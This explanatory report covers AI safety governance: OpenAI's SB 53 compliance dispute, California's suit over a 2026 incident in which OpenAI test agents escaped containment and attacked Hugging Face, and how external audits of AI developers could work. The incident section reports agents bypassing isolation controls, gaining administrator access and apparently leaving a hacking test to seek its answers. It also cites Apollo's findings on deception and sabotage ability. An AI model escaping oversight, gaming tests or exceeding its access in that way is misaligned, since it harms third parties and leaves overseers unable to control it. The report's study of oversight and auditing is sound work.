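| OpenAI wrote that its steady progress through long operations suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy" | Midas Project, though an improvement need not reach the level that triggers safeguards |

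Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found low but non-zero rates of deception, similar to those of earlier models. It also found that GPT-5.3-Codex was much better than GPT-5.2-Codex at sabotage when instructed to attempt it, scoring 0.88 out of 1 compared with 0.66. Apollo noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments that depend on a model being unable to do harm. OpenAI's reason for omitting the safeguards was an argument of this type, because it relied on the model lacking an ability.

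OpenAI also treated uncertainty about the model's cybersecurity ability differently from uncertainty about its autonomy. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, but it applied the misuse safeguards as a precaution because it could not rule that out. It had no definitive measure of autonomy either, but it accepted indirect tests as sufficient reason not to apply safeguards. OpenAI may have had stronger evidence about autonomy than about cybersecurity. But applying its cybersecurity rule to autonomy would have meant asking whether the tests could rule out the ability, which is a harder standard to meet.

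An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the company had no doubt it was complying with SB 53 and similar laws. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If it did bring a case, it would first have to persuade a judge that OpenAI had misread its own safety framework. A judge may read an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 was too new for anyone to know whether a court would treat a safety framework the same way.

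Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law demands so little. A company chooses its own plan and can change it, and it only has to follow the plan and be honest about it. Three months later, OpenAI named a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, as its framework under SB 53, which made a dispute like this one less likely to become a legal case.

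### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped the environment where OpenAI was testing experimental models. They attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data, for about two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had apparently been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets.

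OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, listed safeguards that included limits on what running models can send out of their environment. According to California, the company had also assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight. In a report on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that the models had bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet and had compromised parts of its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. It promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. It also said that the incident had not affected customer data, presumably that of its own customers.

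SB 53, the first US law on catastrophic AI risk, does not clearly require a report to the state about an event like the Hugging Face intrusion, in which hundreds of agents broke into the company's systems over more than two days. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident when it causes death or bodily injury. Hugging Face reported access to data, not injuries, so the intrusion appears to fall below that threshold. The law also covers models that use deception to get round their developer's controls, but only when this materially increases catastrophic risk, and it excludes behaviour that a test was designed to elicit. It is unclear whether that exclusion applies to agents that leave a hacking test to look for the answers.

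OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July, but California still had no complete account of what else had happened. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) records that Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI for information on the 30th. A group of 15 states also pressed the company to account for the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

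*California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, says that, according to California, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed 27. If both numbers count the same kind of event, at most about a third of the incidents were public. OpenAI may have had a defensible reason for the difference, such as leaving out minor incidents. Even so, an assessment based only on public documents, like the White House scorecard, would have missed most of the incidents at OpenAI, which scored highest on it.

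### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, OpenAI's non-profit and commercial arms, on 16 November 2026. No court has yet ruled on the allegations in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

The state accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It alleges that the company left out or removed protections it puts in its public models, missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also lists other targets, including a foreign government's health databases, and says that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. For anyone relying on rules that developers write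 for themselves, the most damaging allegation is that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

The front page of the complaint cites two California laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code lets public authorities act against a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares. The front page does not cite SB 53, but the state could still use it, because the ban on "unlawful" practices allows claims based on the breach of another statute. The complaint's opening paragraphs rely instead on misleading statements and inadequate safeguards.

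Both laws long predate the AI industry and avoid some of SB 53's limits. A claim about misleading statements does not require anyone to have been injured, and it can cover promises in blog posts and product announcements as well as those in a statutory framework. But it depends on what the company said, so a developer that had promised less would be harder to sue. The nuisance claim requires no promise, but the state has to show that the testing endangered the public, and OpenAI can answer that the July attack mainly harmed one company. Bonta in effect replies that any product or service connected to the internet could be at risk next time.

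OpenAI also had an earlier agreement with the same attorney general. When the company restructured in October 2025, the California Attorney General's Office said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that it had secured concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized". Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a trade newsletter's summary of a Politico article, describes the agreement as binding and says it required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. A promise made to a named official in return for something valuable ought to be easier to enforce than a policy a company can rewrite. But the complaint's front page does not list the agreement among the legal grounds, and the opening paragraphs do not mention it. The agreement could still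 serve as evidence of what OpenAI had promised, or Bonta could enforce it separately.

California and OpenAI disagree about how cooperative the company has been, and Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports both sides. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would help to "advance strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry". He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying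 agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals.

Pusateri also objected that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. METR gave this some support when it told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. But Judge Hand rejected the same defence from a tug owner in 1932. If every developer tests dangerous models with weak containment, the whole industry may have been too slack. That would also be a good reason for a rule that covers all developers, which a suit against one company cannot create.

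The state wants $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law by each defendant, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If a judge treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the judge counted each misled customer as a violation, a million customers would bring the penalty to $2.5 billion for each defendant. The state is also asking OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

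Bonta also wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, and the state could face the difficulty that defeated the Federal Trade Commission in the LabMD case. That federal decision does not bind a California court, but if a judge ordered OpenAI to test its models with adequate safeguards, the court would face the same contest between experts at the next incident over whether its safeguards were adequate. It would be much easier to enforce an order that required OpenAI to keep experimental models with hacking abilities off the public internet and to report every escape to the state within a fixed number of days.

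## What an external audit of an AI developer would have to establish

If a court ordered OpenAI to keep its experimental hacking models off the public internet, someone would have to check that it complied. Developers' promises about model weights need checking too. An outside auditor needs a standard to judge the developer against, enough access to see what its staff and systems do in practice, and backing from someone the developer can't ignore. Without that backing, the developer can narrow or end the audit when its questions become uncomfortable.

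### Which standard the auditor should apply

An auditor could hold a developer to its own framework, but would then find violations only where the framework is precise. The auditor could instead use established standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, examined these two along with several NIST publications and the Cloud Security Alliance's controls. It looked for assumptions that do not hold in a data centre that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models.

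Its main finding is that the standards were not written with AI training in mind. Many of the controls are still essential in a training cluster, but an auditor who applied only the existing text could miss important ways to gain access to the model weights.

Checkpoints are one such route. Training a large model can take months and hardware sometimes fails, so the cluster regularly saves a copy of the weights from which it can resume. A 90-day run that saves a checkpoint every six hours produces 360 of them, and a thief who takes one from the final week gets nearly the finished model. For an AI developer, it is more important to know who can read the checkpoints and whether anyone could tamper with one than whether the company makes them often enough and can restore them. An auditor used to ordinary companies would probably treat checkpoints as backups and ask only about frequency and restoration.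 The gap analysis found that existing standards do not cover access or tampering well enough.

Traffic inside the cluster is also hard to inspect. Conventional network security relies mainly on firewalls that inspect data entering and leaving the building, but most traffic in a training cluster stays inside because the chips constantly exchange results. The volume can be too high for ordinary inspection equipment, and the specialised networks that connect the chips have nowhere to install it. An auditor who confirmed that every firewall works would still not know what an intruder could do once inside.

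The administrators' tools are a third weak point. Each server typically contains a small separate computer that lets staff restart or reprogram the machine remotely. These controllers, and the software that assigns work and updates the equipment, make up the management plane. An intruder who takes control of it may be able to spread across the whole cluster, so the gap analysis recommends putting it in the most protected category of network.

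*Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends an "overlay", a supplement that adapts an existing catalogue of controls to a particular setting. Developers would start from NIST's controls for high-impact systems, in SP 800-53B, and record where a training cluster needs different or additional ones. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues also extends NIST's catalogue. This approach is sensible because auditors already know the catalogue and would have to learn only the additions. For now, developers either treat a training cluster as an ordinary data centre or improvise their own controls, which may be excellent but which an auditor can't easily compare with a rival's.

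The gap analysis compares documents with a typical design and does not test a real cluster. It also leaves out shared data centres and the servers that run finished models, which hold the same weights. The overlay lists safeguards without specifying which attackers they should stop, so an auditor would need to pair it with a goal such as one of RAND's security levels.

Auditors of other AI risks have less to work with. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers' claims about losing control of their models are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face intrusion, thinks outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence, as scientists do, before anyone talks of auditing. That seems right for loss of control, where nobody has a settled way to measure the danger, but it applies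 less to the security of weights. An auditor knows how to check whether copying the weights requires a second person's approval, and could start there while the science of the harder questions develops.

### How deep the audit should go

Two auditors can apply the same standard and reach conclusions that deserve very different amounts of trust, because one saw much more than the other. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes labelling every audit with one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

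| Level | Typical duration | What the auditor sees | What the auditor still takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, from the outside; written statements by the company | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or longer | Part of the systems' inner workings; samples of logs; incident records; staff in several departments | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | $1 million or more |
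| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything, including the weights and any internal decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, tests of the hardware and short-notice visits | That nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

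At AAL-1, the auditor mainly runs tests on one model. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This kind of audit gives little assurance that the model's weights are secure. The auditor reads the company's description of its safeguards and interviews key staff about who reports to whom, but doesn't find out whether employees follow the rules.

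At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, read the records of past decisions, and ask staff how those decisions are made in practice. Brundage and colleagues expect this to expose negligence, cherry-picked test results and basic security failures. The audit would not expose problems in areas the auditor did not examine.

An AAL-3 auditor can examine any system or decision, and someone other than the developer pays for the audit. AAL-4 is for situations in which the auditor has to assume that a rich and determined organisation is trying to cheat, such as checking whether the United States and China are both keeping an agreement on AI safety. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible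 by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it. They thought, with much less confidence, that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

RAND's security levels describe how strong a developer's defences are, while assurance levels describe how thoroughly someone has checked them. A developer might have defences that would stop a state intelligence agency but have had only an AAL-1 audit, which would give outsiders little reason to believe the defences are that strong. A high assurance level doesn't imply strong security either, since a thorough audit can establish that the defences are weak.

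Brundage and colleagues also warn against "abstraction errors", in which someone draws a conclusion about a whole company from one part of it. A customer makes this mistake by treating a SOC 2 report on a chatbot's website as evidence about the training cluster. To prevent this, they propose auditing the whole organisation, including its hardware, its management and the models it uses only internally.

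The AALs are a proposal, and the lists of what each level can detect are informed predictions. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, which might benefit from more demand for audits. But under the AALs, auditors have to disclose what they took on trust, which few public statements about AI audits currently do.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

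A recent review shows what an auditor can learn with inside access to a developer. It concerned the speed of AI research, not security, but the access problems were much the same. In August 2026 Anthropic said in a published Risk Report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

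The public sentence was not false, but a reader would reasonably have concluded from it that the factor was comfortably below two. An auditor without the private version could not have discovered how close the number was to two or how uncertain it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

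METR also made its own estimate, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, describes. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. By October the team had what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". The work was close to AAL-2 in length and method, although METR examined one question and not the whole company.

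METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement, from a combined index of test scores, was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, so METR's estimate of about two depended partly on its other evidence.

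Readers could not see most of that evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose that redactions had happened, and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, such as estimates of progress in algorithms. The public therefore has to take the conclusion largely on METR's word. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out some of the uncertainty when it summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without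 mentioning the limit to well-specified tasks.

Anthropic also controlled the scope of the review. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped that check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The company may have had a good reason, but an auditor with legal authority could have continued the check, while METR could only report that it had been dropped.

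Earlier reviews show how much the terms of access can vary, even at one company. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the same risk, it saw some non-public material but had far less access than was given later. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence in the report inadequate. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), covered a different part of the August report and relied on the company's internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but did not, and it redacted nothing. Even a review with limited access can therefore find errors of reasoning in a document, but it can't tell whether the document leaves something out.

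### Who could require an audit

Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, and another developer could refuse. Mitch and colleagues compare four ways to organise security oversight for AI developers, which differ mainly in what makes a developer take part.

| Option | What gives it force | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards, run by a new institute in the Commerce Department | An act of Congress, with penalties and power to suspend operations | High | High | High |
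| Authorisation for federal use, as an extension of FedRAMP | Loss of government business | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry consortium | Loss of a publicly listed certificate | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Market pressure | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, and nobody has tried any of these schemes on AI developers. The reasoning is that a voluntary scheme has to keep its demands modest, or companies won't join. A developer that sells little to the government loses almost nothing by refusing federal authorisation, however dangerous its models are. Only the first option covers every developer of high-risk models, and the researchers think it is the only one with much chance of setting a standard that could stop nation-state attackers.

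The "high" rating for compliance is too high unless Congress also funds enough staff. The US health department has clear legal authority over medical records, yet its desk audits found that nearly all the organisations it checked fell short on managing risk. The low rating for the fourth option may be slightly too low. That option would let developers use government teams to test their defences and government programmes to vet their staff, and a company could find it hard to replace either on its own.

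The options can also be combined. For example, an industry body drafts the electric grid's security standards and a federal commission approves them. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for auditors, with a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of US listed companies. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body for AI. Where such a body would fall in the table depends on whether a developer could refuse to join and whether a public authority could overrule its standards if they were too weak.

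Mitch and colleagues think the choice should depend on how much harm people expect from frontier AI. Someone who thinks the harm could become catastrophic has reason to accept the burden of the first option, while someone with a milder view may prefer an industry scheme. The case for compulsion is stronger than this suggests for the theft of model weights, because a thief can target the least careful developer.

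### The White House accord

US developers have accepted a voluntary arrangement. In late September 2026, after a meeting with President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that its four points centre on internal controls, outside evaluation and review by an independent committee of each company's board. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it.

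Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described "multiple layers" of oversight, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Companies would review their own risks, outside auditors would follow, and directors would read the auditors' reports. This could help if a company's executives have been hiding bad news from its board, but it doesn't give the public or the government a right to see anything.

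The accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some deadlines with the administration's AI task force in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

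The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for settling the standards, so a company and its auditor may sign a contract before either knows what the auditor will check. The company also writes the standards and chooses the auditor. Auditors in Gujarat produced false reports when factories chose them, and this scheme, unlike Gujarat's, is voluntary. A developer could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm to spend three weeks testing one chatbot. The internal controls Duball describes concern what models can do and whether they break into other systems, so an audit confined to those controls would not cover the theft of model weights.

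Opinions of the accord depend on what people compare it with. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes it as a positive step towards a self-regulatory standard, with important questions still open. Alex Pascal, who directs a Harvard research centre on the internet and society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. BBB National Programs promotes independent industry self-regulation, but it also wants more than voluntary cooperation. Its *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) argues that accountability usually requires standards, transparency and independent evaluation. The article discusses an executive order from earlier in 2026 that, like the accord, is voluntary. Under the order, developers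 may give the government limited access to a model shortly before release.

The accord still has some value. Six named companies have promised a specific act by a specific date, so in January anyone will be able to ask each of them to name its auditor. If the auditors' contracts become public, they will also show how much access each developer was willing to give.

Duball calls the accord a stopgap for federal legislation. Trump opposed such legislation, and Congress was at an impasse over it in September. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had made an earlier House task force's recommendations obsolete. RAND's first option can serve as a yardstick for any federal bill on AI security. A bill that strong would let an agency approve or reject a developer's security plan, inspect its buildings, test its systems by attacking them, and suspend its operations after a serious failure.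 A bill that only required developers to publish their plans would repeat SB 53 at the national level. One that also required an outside audit would resemble the Illinois law.

### Cost, secrecy, capture and small firms

The auditor's fee is unlikely to be a burden for the leading developers. An AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million or more, while RAND put the training cost of GPT-4 alone at $78 million. Fixing whatever the auditor finds could cost more than the audit, as it does for small defence contractors. But that money pays for better security, so a developer that objects to spending it is objecting to the standard rather than to the audit.

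Qualified auditors may be scarcer than the money to pay them. METR's team spent 27 or 28 person-weeks at Anthropic on a single subject. Giving the same attention to four kinds of risk at six companies would take around 660 person-weeks, or 13 people working for a year. That is not many people, but each would need to understand frontier models well, and the developers want to hire the same people. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during this period and declined it. The Pentagon's experience with CMMC suggests training assessors before setting a deadline that depends on them.

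A more serious objection is that an audit could expose a developer's secrets. An auditor who knows where a developer keeps its weights and how it guards them becomes a target for spies, and an auditor who works for several developers could leak one developer's methods to another. Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already share secrets with accountants, potential buyers and penetration testers under strict conditions. The most sensitive documents can stay on the developer's premises, where a few members of the audit team read them under a confidentiality agreement. The public gets a summary, and the board and sometimes a regulator get the full report.

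This answer works better for some secrets than for others. Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence for competitive reasons, which justify hiding it from rivals, and therefore from the public, but not from a regulator bound to keep it confidential. Cotra objects that if evaluators publish only their verdicts, nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, and other scientists can't contribute. For research on how models behave, that is a good reason to publish as much as possible. But a detailed account of gaps in a developer's defences would mostly help thieves, at least until the developer has closed those gaps. In that case, a second auditor could recheck the first auditor's work as a substitute for publication.

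Such a recheck would also reduce the danger of capture, in which the auditor comes to serve the company it audits. Fees are the usual cause. METR took none from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models. But METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An organisation whose work depends on access could be hurt as much by losing it as by losing a client. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Those criteria are sensible, but rules about shares or fees cannot protect an evaluator whom the developer may choose not to invite back. The remedy is for someone other than the developer to appoint the auditor and guarantee its access. If a public body does this, the industry may capture that body too, but publishing the results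 of rechecks would make this easier to notice.

Small firms can fairly complain that the fixed cost of an audit weighs more heavily on them. A $1 million audit takes a tenth of the revenue of a company that earns $10 million a year, and 0.01 per cent of the revenue of one that earns $10 billion. The largest developers might even welcome a rule that their smaller rivals can't afford. The usual response is to set requirements by level of risk. Mitch and colleagues would assign developers to tiers, and Brundage and colleagues reserve AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. Revenue is a poor basis for setting requirements, because thieves choose targets for what the models can do. A small company with a highly capable model should face the same audit as a large one, and if the fee would ruin the company, the government could pay part of it. A security audit would protect little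 at a company whose models are well behind the frontier, or one that gives its weights away.

### Turning "industry best practice" into a testable claim

Suppose a developer announces that its protection of model weights "meets industry best practice". An auditor can't test this claim as worded, because the developer can decide later which companies and practices it meant. The table lists questions that would clarify the claim, the kind of answer that would be specific enough, and the evidence an auditor would need.

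| Question | A testable answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice according to which document? | NIST's high-impact controls, plus a published overlay for training clusters, both with version numbers | A list of every control, its status and the reason for any omission |
| Which weights? | All copies of every model above a stated level of capability, including checkpoints | The developer's inventory, compared with the auditor's own search of its storage |
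| Where? | Every system that holds a copy, owned or rented | Network maps, checked against purchase records and cloud bills |
| Safe from whom? | Criminal groups and the company's own staff, as in RAND's SL3 | Simulated thefts by a team with similar resources, some starting with an employee's login |
| Who can make a copy? | Nobody acting alone, including the administrators of the management plane | Access lists, a year of copying records, and an attempt to make a copy alone |
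| How soon would the company notice a theft? | Within one hour | The time staff take to react when the auditor removes a decoy file |
| For what period? | January to December, or until a major change to the systems | Records from the whole period and a list of changes |
| Who checked, and how deeply? | An auditor appointed by a regulator, at AAL-2 | The contract, the auditor's financial interests, and a full report held by the regulator |

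The developer could instead promise to stop only amateur attackers, or to detect a theft within a week. These promises would be weaker, but an auditor could test them, and customers and regulators could decide whether they were good enough.

Suppose a developer claims to protect every copy of its best model. Its inventory lists 40 stored copies, but the auditor's search finds 52. The other 12 are old checkpoints in a shared folder that 200 researchers can open, so a single search has shown that the claim is false. If the developer had promised only "best practice", it could have replied that researchers everywhere leave checkpoints in shared folders, and that might have been true.

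The copying records need more care, because a sample can miss violations. If staff made 2,000 copies during the year, the auditor might draw 60 of the records at random and find that a second person had approved every one. But if 100 of the 2,000 copies had lacked approval, a sample of 60 would still have missed them all about 5 per cent of the time, so up to 100 unapproved copies could plausibly have gone unnoticed. With computer records, the auditor can check all 2,000 instead, as long as the people who make the copies cannot edit the log.

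Simulated thefts are the closest the auditor can get to testing security directly. A successful theft proves that the defences can fail, but a series of failed attempts is much weaker evidence that they work. Defences that a skilled team would penetrate one time in five would survive three independent attempts about half the time. The auditor should therefore report how many attempts the team made, how long it had and what help it received, and should not conclude from three failed attempts that the weights are safe.
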